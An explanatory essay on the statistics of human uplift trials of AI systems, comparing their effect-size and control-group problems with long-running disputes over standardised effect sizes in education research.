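# Human uplift trials and the lessons of disputed effect sizes in education

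## What uplift trials measure and why education research is a useful comparison

A human uplift trial measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. Researchers give the system to some participants but not others, set everyone the same task and compare the results. The method suits everyday questions, such as whether programmers work faster with an AI assistant. Governments and AI companies have also used it to test whether a language model (the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude) makes untrained people better at dangerous tasks, such as laboratory work with viruses or breaking into computers.

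Uplift is always relative to a baseline. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, measures it against a "status quo", such as a person with an internet connection. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, define harmful capability uplift as the ability to cause harm that a user gains from an advanced model beyond what conventional tools allow. By either definition, someone who follows a chatbot's instructions gains no uplift if they could have found the same instructions in a library.

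Organizations use the word "uplift" differently. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of proposed standards, the research institute RAND counts any gain in human performance as uplift, the UK AI Safety Institute associates the term with bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI used it in 2024 for the change from one model version to the next. The word also implies improvement, although a trial may find no change or a loss.

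### A trial in miniature

Suppose researchers want to know whether a chatbot helps beginners with a capture-the-flag challenge, a security exercise in which participants break into a prepared system to find a hidden token. They recruit 200 beginners and randomly assign 100 to each of two groups, called arms. Both arms may search the web. The AI arm may also use the chatbot, while the control arm may not use any language model, a setup called internet-only control. By the end of the day, 30 people in the AI arm and 20 in the control arm have found the token. The outcome is whether a participant finds the token, and the estimate is the difference between the two success rates, 10 percentage points. Dividing the AI arm's rate by the control arm's instead gives a risk ratio of 1.5.

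Random assignment is the reason to credit the chatbot with those ten points. Each participant has two potential results, Y(1) with the chatbot and Y(0) without it, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both, so the trial compares groups instead. Because chance alone decides who goes into which arm, the arms differ only by luck in skill, patience, practice with chatbots and everything that nobody measured. The control arm's average therefore estimates what the AI arm would have scored without the chatbot. If the beginners had picked their own arms, the keener ones might have chosen the chatbot and might have done better even without it.

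This logic gives only an average effect. The figures above could come from a chatbot that helped ten people in every hundred succeed who would otherwise have failed, and hindered nobody. They could also come from one that helped twenty-five succeed but misled fifteen who would have managed alone. The logic also requires that everyone in the AI arm gets the same treatment and that one person's assignment doesn't affect other people's results. The first condition fails if the provider updates the chatbot during the trial, and the second fails if a control participant reads the chatbot's answers on a neighbour's screen.

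Luck can still deal the better beginners to one arm. A confidence interval expresses how far luck might have moved the estimate. For success rates p₁ and p₀ in arms of n₁ and n₀ people, the standard error of the difference is

√[ p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₀(1 − p₀)/n₀ ]

which here comes to √(0.3 × 0.7/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100), or about 0.061. The 95% confidence interval reaches 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate, so it runs from −2 to +22 percentage points. Researchers who computed intervals this way in trial after trial would catch the true effect about 95 times in 100. This interval contains zero, so the result is compatible with a useless chatbot. It is just as compatible with a chatbot that doubles the success rate from 20% to 40%, because 20 points lie as far above the estimate as zero lies below it.

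With 400 people in each arm, the same success rates would give an interval half as wide, from 4 to 16 points. But participants cost money, and many trials stay small. In *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, Tegan McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend that developers state clearly what an uplift experiment does and does not have the statistical power to show. Even a narrow interval accounts only for chance variation, so it does not widen when control participants secretly use a chatbot or when the exercise has little in common with a real intrusion.

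### Who runs these trials and who relies on them

Universities, independent institutes, government bodies and AI companies all run uplift trials. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial by the research organisation Active Site in which 153 novices spent eight weeks in a laboratory. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* describes the company's investment in laboratory trials of novices on harmless stand-in tasks.

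Companies can use such evidence to apply their safety frameworks, which are published rules that link a model's abilities to the protections it needs. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), one threshold concerns systems that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets its "High" threshold for biology at meaningful help to novices, relative to the tools available in 2021, and lists laboratory studies among the "deep dives" that can check the results of automated tests. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has thresholds named "CBRN uplift" (for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats) and "Cyber uplift", both defined relative to a world without generative AI. All three companies describe the kind of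 comparison that a trial estimates, but none attaches a number to it.

The law uses uplift evidence less directly. Developers who sign the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which helps them show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, commit to evaluating their most capable models for systemic risks. CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, gives benchmarks, red teaming (deliberate attempts to draw harmful behaviour out of a model) and human uplift studies as examples of what the Code calls for. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to satisfy both the Code and California's frontier AI law, and reused its novice threshold there as a risk tier. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adds New York's RAISE Act to the list of laws that require developers to report safety evaluations publicly.

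People who run trials disagree about how the results should enter such decisions. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues against formal hypothesis tests because regulators and designers do not currently face a go-or-no-go choice that depends on one unambiguous answer. It says trials should instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do. The company thresholds fit that view badly, since a model either counts as having crossed one or does not. But OpenAI considers all the available evidence when deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold, and it has treated models as having done so when it could not rule it out. Under that policy, the upper end of a confidence interval matters more than the point estimate, and reporting only that the result was not significant is of little use.

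### The quarrel over rankings in education

Education researchers have been comparing groups of pupils in this way for much longer, and they have argued since at least the 1980s about what to do with the results. Their trials measure different outcomes, such as the number of flaws children spot in a text or their knowledge of earth science. To compare these results, reviewers divide the difference between two groups' average scores by a standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. This gives the standardised effect size, or d. Reviewers then average the d values for each topic, such as homework or feedback, and rank the topics.

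Two well-known league tables of this sort are John Hattie's *Visible Learning* (2009) and the toolkit of the Education Endowment Foundation, the British government's designated "what works" centre for education. Simpson, in *The misdirection of public policy*, quotes a figure from a government white paper that nearly two thirds of school leaders use the toolkit. Simpson and other critics hold that a topic's rank reflects how easily researchers can design a sensitive experiment on it, and is no guide to how much pupils gain.

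Anyone with two groups' scores can calculate the effect sizes that critics dispute in education, and demand for comparable numbers is growing in AI policy too. Vaccaro and colleagues want developers and regulators to measure harmful uplift as standard practice. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* argues that policymakers cannot aggregate findings from studies with different definitions, outcome measures and analyses. Educators met the same demand with a common scale, which led to much of the later trouble with effect sizes.

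### Nine difficulties that practitioners report

Published accounts of uplift trials often leave out what went wrong, which makes it hard to tell whether these trials share education research's problems. Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts and interviewed 16 practitioners in July and August 2025, for 30 to 70 minutes each. Thirteen worked at universities or independent research institutes, and only one worked at an AI company.

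The conversations covered 16 studies, six of them mainly about biology. Seven aimed at least partly to gauge worst-case misuse. All but one were randomised trials with at least an AI arm and a control arm. The interviewees did not expect three of the studies ever to be published, for security or commercial reasons. The studies ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. With 110 people split evenly between two arms, the difference between the invented trial's success rates of 30% and 20% would have a confidence interval from about −6 to +26 percentage points.

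Paskov and colleagues identified nine challenges from the transcripts and sorted them by the kind of validity each one threatens. Construct validity is how well what researchers do and measure matches the idea they mean to study. Internal validity is how sound the claim is that the treatment caused the difference. External validity is how far the result applies to other people, settings and times. Paskov and colleagues also graded how specific each challenge is to language models. "Intensified" challenges existed in older trials, and the usual remedies still largely work. "Transformed" challenges also existed in older trials, but the usual remedies are no longer enough. "Native" challenges have little or no precedent.

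| Challenge | Validity at risk | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring only some of the possible pathways | Construct | Intensified |
| Choosing a control condition when AI is everywhere | Construct | Transformed |
| Recruiting the relevant population | External | Intensified |
| Uneven and changing AI literacy | Internal, external | Transformed |
| Keeping the AI system constant during the trial | Construct, internal | Native |
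| Spillovers and contamination between arms | Internal | Transformed |
| Expectancy effects | Internal, external | Transformed |
| Documentation under commercial and security limits | External | Intensified |
| Interpreting results across models and time | External | Intensified |

By this count, eight of the nine have a history in other fields, which is a fair reason to read the work from those fields. The grades deserve only moderate weight, because two of the authors assigned them and a third settled disagreements, and the team offers them as aids to interpretation. The interviewees were also a narrow group, with 14 at institutions in the United States.

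Nothing in the table concerns the units of an effect or the averaging of several effects. Paskov and colleagues left out a fourth kind of validity, which concerns statistical estimation, because their interviewees' difficulties lay in defining, identifying and generalising effects. Much of the education dispute is about these omitted topics. Simpson stresses that the original school studies may be sound, and that the errors begin when somebody compares and combines their effect sizes. Practitioners running a single trial have little reason to notice this problem, which becomes pressing only when others start to compare trials.

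### Where the comparison is weak

Education trials usually measure what a pupil can do later, without help. Simpson describes a trial in which Lumbelli and colleagues randomly assigned 28 children to a control group or to three sessions of looking for gaps and unclear passages in texts while listening to a recording of an adult's comments on them. Both groups then checked a similar text. The trained children found or corrected 3.64 lapses on average, and the control group 2.36. The difference of 1.28 reflects something the trained children had learned. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, by contrast, participants in the AI arm could use the language models during every laboratory session, including those in which they completed their tasks.

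An uplift trial measures a person and a tool together. Its result can change when the developer releases a better model, even if the person has learned nothing, and the effect may vanish when access ends. For example, a driver who crosses a strange city using satellite navigation may be no better at finding the way without it the next day. Education findings about forgetting, or about whether a skill carries over to new problems, therefore need reworking before anyone applies them to uplift. Findings about scales, comparison groups and samples need less reworking because they apply to any two sets of scores.

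For misuse, the assisted result is usually the relevant one, because an attacker has no reason to stop using the chatbot before the attempt. Unassisted skill matters if, for example, the provider notices the misuse and closes the account halfway through. A trial that lets participants use the tool until the end cannot separate what they learned from what they looked up.

The other weakness of the comparison is that schools mostly care about the average pupil, or the average within a group such as disadvantaged children, while decisions about misuse, as Paskov and colleagues point out, frequently depend on rare or hostile behaviour. For example, on a test marked out of 100, one tool might add two marks to every participant's score, while another takes two participants in every 100 from zero to full marks and does nothing for the rest. The mean gain is two marks in both cases, but only the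 second tool is alarming for a weapons threshold.

The company thresholds do not settle which of these matters. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the revised rules, points out that the biology threshold could refer to enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. If the lower figure is the relevant one, ordinary trials would provide little evidence. Suppose two people in a group of 200 would succeed with or without AI, and the group is divided at random into two equal arms. Both successes will land in the AI arm about one time in four, so a result of two against none is weak evidence that the tool had any effect.

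## How the choice of scale changes the size of an effect

A raw effect is the difference between two arms in the units that the researchers measured, such as marks or words read per minute. It is easy to understand when the unit is familiar, but few people outside a trial know what two extra marks on its home-made test are worth. The d values that education reviewers rank replace those units with standard deviations. For an uplift trial, the formula is:

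d = (mean score in the AI arm − mean score in the control arm) / standard deviation

Suppose three control participants score 40, 50 and 60 on a test, and the AI arm averages 56. The standard deviation of the control scores is 10, so d is 6/10, or 0.6. In another trial the control participants score 20, 50 and 80, and the AI arm again averages 56. The standard deviation is now 30, and d is 0.2. The chatbot added six marks both times, but d is three times as large in the trial whose control participants resembled each other. (Selecting similar participants, and so enlarging d, is called range restriction.)

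### Which standard deviation to divide by

A trial has at least two arms, each with its own standard deviation, and the choice between them can change the result. Coe (2002), in *It's the Effect Size, Stupid*, describes an experiment in which Dowson randomly allocated 38 children to hear a story and answer 20 questions about it, either at 9 am or at 3 pm. The morning group averaged 15.2 correct answers and the afternoon group 17.9, a difference of 2.7. The standard deviation was 4.12 in the morning and 2.10 in the afternoon. One way to combine them is the pooled standard deviation:

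pooled SD = √[ ((n₁ − 1)SD₁² + (n₀ − 1)SD₀²) / (n₁ + n₀ − 2) ]

Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of people in the two groups. With 19 children in each, the pooled standard deviation is 3.3 and d is 0.8. Dividing by the morning group's standard deviation instead gives 0.7, and dividing by the afternoon group's gives 1.3. Coe suspects that the test was too easy for the afternoon children, so their scores bunched near the maximum. If so, the morning group's standard deviation is the better one to use. When two valid methods disagree, he advises reporting both results.

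Dividing the difference in mean scores by the control arm's standard deviation has the advantage that the treatment cannot have altered that figure. Pooling the standard deviations of both arms draws on more people and so gives a steadier estimate, but it works only if both arms have the same underlying spread. An AI system could easily make the spreads differ. A chatbot that mostly helps the weakest participants narrows the spread of scores, and one that only skilled users can exploit widens it. The pooled figure then partly reflects the treatment's effect, so the control arm's standard deviation is the safer choice for an uplift trial unless that arm is very small.

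### What one extra word per minute is worth

In June 2026 the Center for Global Development, a think tank in Washington, published *The Illusion of Comparability Among Standardised Effect Sizes* (Rossiter, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a study of how much these matters affect education research. It draws on 197 studies of education programmes in low- and middle-income countries, 45 of which measured how many words children could correctly read aloud in a minute. Because those 45 studies share a raw unit, dividing each study's standardised effect by its raw effect shows how many standard deviations one extra word per minute was worth.

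Across 66 estimates, a gain of one word per minute in reading speed equalled between 0.03 standard deviations, in a South African study of reading in Setswana, and 0.55, in a Ugandan study of reading in Lugwere. The median was 0.06. To reach an effect size (d) of 0.3, a programme would therefore need to add about five words per minute in a typical study, but only about half a word per minute in the Lugwere study.

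Some of this variation could be real, since reading one more word per minute does not represent the same progress in every language. Rossiter and colleagues note that children begin to understand what they read at roughly 35 to 45 words per minute in languages with regular spelling, such as Setswana, and at 60 to 70 in English. Raw effects are therefore not fully comparable across languages either. But a difference of that size cannot explain an eighteenfold range, and the range was almost fivefold among the English-language tests alone.

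The effect size d is the gain divided by the standard deviation, so similar values of d can represent very different gains. Programmes in Kenya and Uganda both trained teachers, supplied materials and used the same reading test. In Kenya, children in the programme read 45 words per minute and control children read 31, a gain of 14. In Uganda the gain was about 2. The control group's standard deviation was 29 words per minute in Kenya and only 4 in Uganda, where 96% of control children scored zero. This gives a d of about 0.5 in both countries, although the gain in Kenya was about seven times as large.

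Converting effects to words per minute also changes which programmes look best. Rossiter and colleagues ranked 85 positive effects by standard deviations and again by words per minute. A programme in Yemen fell from 5th place to 58th because its d of 1.12 was equivalent to 2.5 extra words per minute, while a Kenyan effect with a d of 0.72 was equivalent to 19.9. The two rankings agreed fairly well overall, with a rank correlation of 0.82 (1 would mean identical order), but that is little help to a funder who chooses from the top of the list.

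Papers also cause confusion by using different standard deviations. Of the 119 papers that reported standardised effects, 67 used the standard deviation of the control or comparison group, 32 used that of a pooled or full sample, and 20 did not make clear which they had used. When Rossiter and colleagues recalculated the Yemeni result from the original data, d ranged from about 0.4 to more than 1.0, depending on which group and which point in the programme the standard deviation came from.

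Readers can rarely convert a standardised effect back to its original units. Only 40 of the 171 peer-reviewed papers in the collection (23%) gave both raw and standardised effects. The share of papers giving any raw effect fell from 78% before 2010 to 43% from 2020 onwards.

Rossiter and colleagues still want researchers to report standardised effects, but with the raw effect and the distribution of scores behind the standard deviation, both of which researchers already have. Keeping standardised effects is reasonable, because 60% of the papers used tests that the researchers had designed themselves, and marks on different tests have no common unit. Standardised effects can be comparable when every study divides by the same external standard deviation. PISA, an international test of school pupils, has one because its designers set a standard deviation in a reference population equal to 100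 points. Always dividing by the control group's standard deviation would not make effects comparable, since control groups and tests differ from study to study. Rossiter and colleagues did not collect their studies systematically, and their evidence is clearest for reading speed, but the choice of standard deviation can change the effect size on any test.

### One result on five scales

Many uplift trials record only success or failure, and they often report ratios instead of d. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues included a cell culture task, in which participants had to keep cells alive and growing. In the AI arm 53 of 77 people succeeded (68.8%), and in the internet-only control arm 42 of 76 did (55.3%). If p₁ is the success rate with AI and p₀ the rate without it, the same four counts give five different effects:

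| Scale | Formula | Calculation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage-point difference | p₁ − p₀ | 53/77 − 42/76 | 13.6 points |
| Risk ratio | p₁ / p₀ | (53/77) / (42/76) | 1.25 |
| Odds ratio | [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)] | (53/24) / (42/34) | 1.79 |
| Failure ratio | (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) | (24/77) / (34/76) | 0.70 |
| d | ln(odds ratio) × √3/π | ln(1.79) × 0.551 | 0.32 |

A press release could accurately describe the same result by saying that AI made success 25% more likely, raised the odds of success by 79% or cut failures by 30%. Readers are most likely to misunderstand the odds. Odds are successes divided by failures, so 42 successes and 34 failures give odds of 1.24, while the chance of success is 0.55. Someone who takes "79% higher odds" to mean "79% more likely to succeed" overstates the increase about threefold.

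Risk ratios also depend on whether one counts successes or failures. The AI arm had 1.25 times the control arm's success rate, but the control arm had 1.44 times the AI arm's failure rate. Odds ratios don't have this problem, since the odds ratio for failure is 1 divided by the odds ratio for success.

The conversion to d needs an assumption that nobody can check from the counts, which is that each participant has some amount of skill and succeeds when it passes a fixed threshold. If skill follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal one, then the logarithm of the odds ratio measures how far the AI arm's curve has shifted. Dividing that logarithm by the standard logistic curve's standard deviation, π/√3 or about 1.81, gives a d of 0.32. Assuming a normal curve gives 0.36. Scoring each success as 1 and each failure as 0, then dividing the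 difference in means by the control arm's standard deviation, gives 0.27. A reviewer who finds a d for a pass-or-fail outcome should therefore ask how the researchers calculated it.

Expressing the result on a different scale adds no evidence. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −2 to +29 percentage points, so it includes zero, and the intervals for the three ratios all include 1. The odds ratio of 1.79 and the risk ratio of 1.25 come from the same 153 people, although the odds ratio looks more impressive.

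### What "four times" can mean

A ratio without its baseline leaves out most of what a decision-maker needs. AI might raise the success rate on one task from 1% to 4% and on another from 20% to 80%. Both are fourfold increases:

| Scale | From 1% to 4% | From 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk ratio | 4 | 4 |
| Percentage-point difference | 3 points | 60 points |
| Extra successes per 1,000 people | 30 | 600 |
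| Odds ratio | 4.1 | 16 |
| Failure ratio | 0.97 | 0.25 |
| d (from the odds ratio) | 0.78 | 1.53 |

Standardising doesn't solve the problem. Coe reports that the statistician Jacob Cohen called a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, but acknowledged the danger of using these labels out of context. By these labels, the change from 1% to 4% is almost a large effect, although 96 people in 100 still fail.

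Odds ratios are easily confused with ratios of accuracies. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) compared novices with and without access to language models on eight sets of computer-based biology problems. The abstract states that novices with the models were 4.16 times more accurate, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The results section labels this an odds-ratio interval and gives adjusted accuracy as approximately 5% without the models and over 17% with them. Those accuracies have a ratio of about 3.4 and an odds ratio of about 3.9, so 4.16 appears to be an odds ratio described as a ratio of accuracies.

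Confusing the odds ratio with the risk ratio makes only a modest difference here, because odds and probabilities are nearly equal when success is rare. It would matter far more on an easier test. When the success rate rises from 20% to 80%, the odds ratio is 16 but the risk ratio is only 4.

The ranking of the individual tests in that study also depends on the scale. On a virology test, the mean score rose from 0.051 without the models to 0.277 with them. On a test about human pathogens, it rose from 0.104 to 0.413, which Zhang and colleagues describe as nearly four times the control score and as a larger gap than on the virology test. The gap is larger in points, at 31 against 23, but the virology score rose by a factor of 5.4, so virology ranks first by ratio. Rossiter and colleagues found the same kind of change in rank among reading programmes, but here it occurs even though neither scale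 uses a standard deviation.

### Matching the scale to the question

Estimating how many more attackers would succeed with AI requires the percentage-point difference. If N people make an attempt, the expected number of extra successes is N × (p₁ − p₀), where p₁ and p₀ are the success rates with and without AI. A risk ratio can give the same answer only when combined with the baseline rate. The formula assumes that AI doesn't change the number of attempts. If 100 people would try without AI and 1% would succeed, one success is expected. If AI raises the number of people trying to 300 and the success rate to 2%, six successes are expected, although the success rate has only doubled. A trial cannot measure the part of this increase that comes from additional attempts, because the researchers decide how many people take part.

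Applying a result to people with a different baseline is harder. If the cell culture result were applied to a task that only 1% of people would manage without AI, the success rate would rise to about 1.2% assuming the risk ratio of 1.25 stayed the same, 1.8% assuming the odds ratio of 1.79 did, and 14.6% assuming the difference of 13.6 points did. Among 1,000 people, that means about 2, 8 or 136 extra successes. One trial of one task cannot show which assumption is right, so the forecast depends heavily on a choice that the forecaster may not have noticed making. Trials at several levels of difficulty would help, because researchers could see which measure varies least.

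Days or hours are the natural scale for measuring how much time AI saves. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the AI arm succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average (P = 0.02). This average covers a fixed period and includes people who had not succeeded by its end. Because participants worked on several tasks at once, Hong and colleagues treat the figure as a sign of overall efficiency rather than the speed of a single task. Even so, a difference in days is more useful to someone planning a response than the same difference in standard deviations. A ratio of times can also be useful if the tool saves a similar proportion of the time on short and long tasks.

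The odds ratio suits questions about how a tool changes a person's odds, particularly when one statistical model covers several stages of a task. Hong and colleagues used such a model to compare how far participants progressed through each task. They estimated one odds ratio per task for reaching a more advanced step, and the estimated probability that AI helped ranged from 81% to 96% across the tasks.

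The odds ratio between two arms generally differs from the change in any one person's odds. Suppose half the participants have a 10% chance of success without AI, the other half have a 90% chance, and AI multiplies everyone's odds by four. Their chances rise to about 31% and 97%. The success rate of the whole arm rises from 50% to 64%, which is an odds ratio of only 1.8. To estimate the individual change, researchers need to account for differences in skill, so two trials can produce different odds ratios merely because only one of them made this adjustment.

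Coe recommends considering the raw difference in test scores, with a confidence interval, when the scale is familiar, the participants are unusually alike, the scores are far from normally distributed, the groups' standard deviations clearly differ, or the test is unreliable. Several of these conditions are likely in uplift trials that recruit only novices and set them very hard tasks. The standardized difference, d, is best used for unfamiliar scores and reported with the means and standard deviations.

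Whatever scale researchers choose, they should also report the raw counts, because readers can calculate all five effects from the four counts but cannot recover the counts from a ratio. Counts also show how few people a result may depend on. For Hong and colleagues' main outcome, 4 of 77 people completed a sequence of three tasks with AI, and 5 of 76 did so without it. The risk ratio of 0.79 makes it sound as if AI reduced success by a fifth, but two more successes in the AI arm would have raised the ratio to 1.18.

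When participants each attempt many questions, a table of results should give the number of people as well as the number of attempts and successes in each condition. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, ten people did the written and multiple-choice tests, alternating between working with and without the models. Answers from one person tend to resemble each other, so a hundred answers from ten people carry less information than a hundred from a hundred people.

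## What the treatment and control groups each received

An effect on any scale is a difference between two conditions, so it depends on what the control group received as well as on the treatment. Simpson illustrates this with two farmers who each grow two rows of beans. One farmer puts a new fertiliser on one row and nothing on the other. Her fertilised beans average 11 cm and the untreated ones 10 cm, with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so d is 1. The other farmer compares his new fertiliser with manure. His fertilised beans also average 11 cm, but the beans grown with manure average 10.5 cm, so d is only 0.5.

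Both farmers grew equally long beans with their fertilisers, yet a league table would list one product's effect as twice the other's. Both trials are sound, but she measured what fertiliser adds to bare soil, while he measured what it adds to manure. Raw effects have the same problem. The gains are 1 cm in her trial and 0.5 cm in his, and the average of 0.75 cm is not the effect either farmer wanted to know.

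### Homework, feedback and "business as usual"

Education reviews often combine very different comparisons. Simpson describes a 1984 review of homework in which some studies compared homework with no homework, others compared enriched homework with the usual kind, and another compared marking every question with marking a random half. The Education Endowment Foundation's toolkit then merged that review with one that included only studies comparing homework with no homework.

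In research on feedback, the treatment in one study can be the control condition in another. One review included only studies whose control groups received no feedback, and in two thirds of those studies the treatment group received only the correct answer as feedback. In other reviews, some control groups also received the correct answers.

Many studies describe their control group only as "business as usual". In a study of pupils' self-evaluation, the control teachers taught as they always had, which included self-evaluation if they already used it. In a study of an electronic portfolio, the only information given about the control classes is that their teachers received a small stipend.

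Simpson's clearest evidence that the type of control group matters comes from a review of early-years programmes by Camilli and colleagues, who separated the studies on that basis. The average effect was over three times as large when the control group received no intervention, or only an unsystematic one, as when it received an alternative programme. The two sets of studies may have differed in other ways, so the control group may not explain the whole gap. Few other reviews check whether effects vary with the type of control group.

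More studies don't solve the problem, because some topics allow weaker controls than others. Researchers can ethically withhold feedback from volunteers in a laboratory, but no school can leave a class's behaviour unmanaged for an experiment. Feedback would therefore tend to rank above behaviour programmes even if both helped pupils equally.

### One tutor, four comparisons

In *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning*, VanLehn (2012) tabulated the results of his review of human and computer tutoring by what each was compared with. Answer-based software comments only on a pupil's final answer, step-based software on each step of the working, and substep-based software also discusses the reasoning behind a step. The table gives the average d, with the number of effects in brackets.

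| Treatment | Against no tutoring | Against answer-based software | Against step-based software | Against substep-based software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer-based software | 0.31 (165) | | | |
| Step-based software | 0.76 (28) | 0.40 (2) | | |
| Substep-based software | 0.40 (26) | 0.32 (6) | 0.16 (11) | |
| Human tutor | 0.79 (10) | −0.04 (1) | 0.21 (10) | −0.12 (5) |

The average effect of human tutoring is about 0.8 standard deviations, 0.2, or slightly below zero, depending on what it is compared with. Some of these averages are based on very few effect sizes, but the pattern is what we would expect if good software already does much of a tutor's work.

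Subtracting one average effect from another is an unreliable way to compare treatments tested in different studies. Human tutoring had an average effect of 0.79 over no tutoring, and substep-based software had an average effect of 0.40, which suggests that human tutors should beat the software by 0.39. In the five direct comparisons, human tutors did slightly worse than the software. The two averages come from studies with different pupils, tests and versions of "no tutoring". For the same reason, separate trials of an old and a new chatbot, each against web search, are a poor guide to how much more the new one helps than the old one.

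### How "two sigma" became a claim about tutoring

The treatment can be as hard to define as the control. In 1984 Benjamin Bloom, an educational psychologist at the University of Chicago, claimed that individual tutoring raises achievement by two standard deviations, or "two sigma", enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to the 98th. Paul von Hippel's *Two-Sigma Tutoring* (Education Next, 2024) traced the figure to the dissertations of two of Bloom's doctoral students, Joanne Anania and Arthur Burke.

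Anania and Burke randomly assigned pupils in the fourth, fifth and eighth grades to three kinds of teaching for three weeks. The tutored pupils really did outscore the whole-class group by about two standard deviations. But they received much more than a tutor:

| | Whole class | Mastery learning | Tutoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teaching | In class | In class | By a tutor, with no classes |
| Feedback and a second quiz after a low score | No | Yes | Yes |
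| Special training for the instructor | No | No | Yes |
| Gain over whole class, in standard deviations | | About 1.1 | About 2 |

Tutored pupils who scored below 80% on a quiz (90% in Burke's study) received corrections and then took another quiz with new questions. Burke reported that this gave them about an hour more teaching each week than the whole-class group. In Anania's study, tutored pupils' scores rose between the two quizzes by 11 percentage points in week one, 20 in week two and 30 in week three, although Bloom claimed that tutored pupils needed very little corrective work.

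The mastery-learning group, which had feedback and repeat quizzes but no tutor, helps separate the effects of the bundle. Its pupils gained about 1.1 standard deviations, and Von Hippel credits the remaining 0.9 to tutoring. Subtracting is more reliable here than in VanLehn's table because all three groups came from the same experiments, but it still assumes that repeat quizzes help tutored pupils as much as they help a class. The 0.9 also includes any effect of the tutors' training in how to give cues, feedback and praise. Anania and Burke could have measured that effect separately only by training some of the class teachers as well.

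The test covered only the material taught in those three weeks, either probability or map-making, which the researchers chose because the pupils had not studied it before. A 1982 review of 65 tutoring studies found an average effect of 0.33 overall, with 0.84 on narrow tests written by the researchers and 0.27 on broader standardised ones. Only one of the studies reached two sigma. A 2020 review of 96 randomised studies found an average of 0.37, and none of the studies reached two sigma.

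Bloom put "tutoring" at the top of a table of teaching methods, with an effect of 2.00. He said he had adapted the table from one by Herbert Walberg, who put tutoring at 0.40. Bloom kept Walberg's figure but moved it to a separate row for "peer and cross-age remedial tutoring". Because he labelled the larger figure only "tutoring", people could apply it to anything called tutoring. In 2023 Sal Khan, the founder of Khan Academy, promoted its AI tutor in a talk named "The Two Sigma Solution", before anyone had published evidence on what chatbot tutoring achieves.

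The word "tutoring" also covers much weaker treatments. Von Hippel describes four American school districts that bought tutoring from private companies, about half an hour a week per pupil. It had a positive effect only in Chicago, where the average effect size was 0.06. Some Chicago high schools later adopted a programme of 45 minutes a day, with two pupils to each tutor, which raised mathematics scores with effect sizes of 0.16 to 0.37.

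Comparing reviews by the labels they use also causes mistakes. *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), a review of 50 evaluations, found a median effect of 0.66 for tutoring software, well above the 0.37 for human tutors in the 2020 review. This gap doesn't show that software teaches better than people. The software results depended heavily on whether researchers used local or standardised tests, and in the direct comparisons in VanLehn's table, human tutors did slightly better than one kind of software and slightly worse than another.

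### Why trials of AI and learning are hard to compare

"AI access" could easily become another such label. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tried to keep its meaning simple. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture, and write an essay about it. The AI group could use any generative AI tool and had a ChatGPT account open on their computers. The control group could use the web but no generative AI. All the students then took a test without help, and another about a week later.

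Control students answered 56.3% of the questions correctly on the immediate test, and access to AI added 7.2 percentage points, or 0.28 standard deviations. A week later, the control average was 50.0% and access to AI added 3.9 points, or 0.21 standard deviations, though this result is less certain (P = 0.07). The choice of scale matters here too, since the gain shrank by almost half in points but only by a quarter in standard deviations. Scores on the later test, which had ten questions instead of five, were less spread out, so each point was a larger fraction of a standard deviation.

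Contractor and Reyes give three reasons such trials are hard to compare. Many researchers test a modified system instead of the chatbot that students normally use. In one Turkish study, for example, the model gave teacher-designed hints instead of direct solutions. Some trials also compare AI with a strong alternative, such as active learning in class, taking notes or a human tutor, so they measure its advantage over that alternative. Finally, participants in many trials decide how long to work. AI may then change both how much they learn per minute and how many minutes they spend, and the result combines the two. At Middlebury, both groups had the same time limit and used almost all of it.

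All three problems can arise in uplift trials, and the last is easy to overlook. A chatbot may keep discouraged beginners working for hours after they would otherwise have given up. That is a real effect of the tool if attackers also have unlimited time, but it will not appear in a trial with a short time limit. Researchers can record working time and report it alongside success rates.

### The Scale AI and SecureBio trial

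The biology trial by Zhang and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, had a more complicated treatment. Participants in the AI condition could use several models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and compare their answers. Once an hour, they could also use Deep Research, a Google tool that searches the web and writes reports. Zhang and colleagues chose this mixture because a real attacker would not be limited to one company's model. As a result, nobody can attribute the uplift to any one tool.

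The trial had two cohorts. Ten people, mostly without scientific backgrounds, worked through six sets of written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did two sets of longer coding and design tasks, usually one task each. Time limits ranged from 1.5 hours for many of the multiple-choice questions to 13 hours for the longest design task. The smaller cohort made nearly 400 of the roughly 450 attempts, according to the paper's table of assignments.

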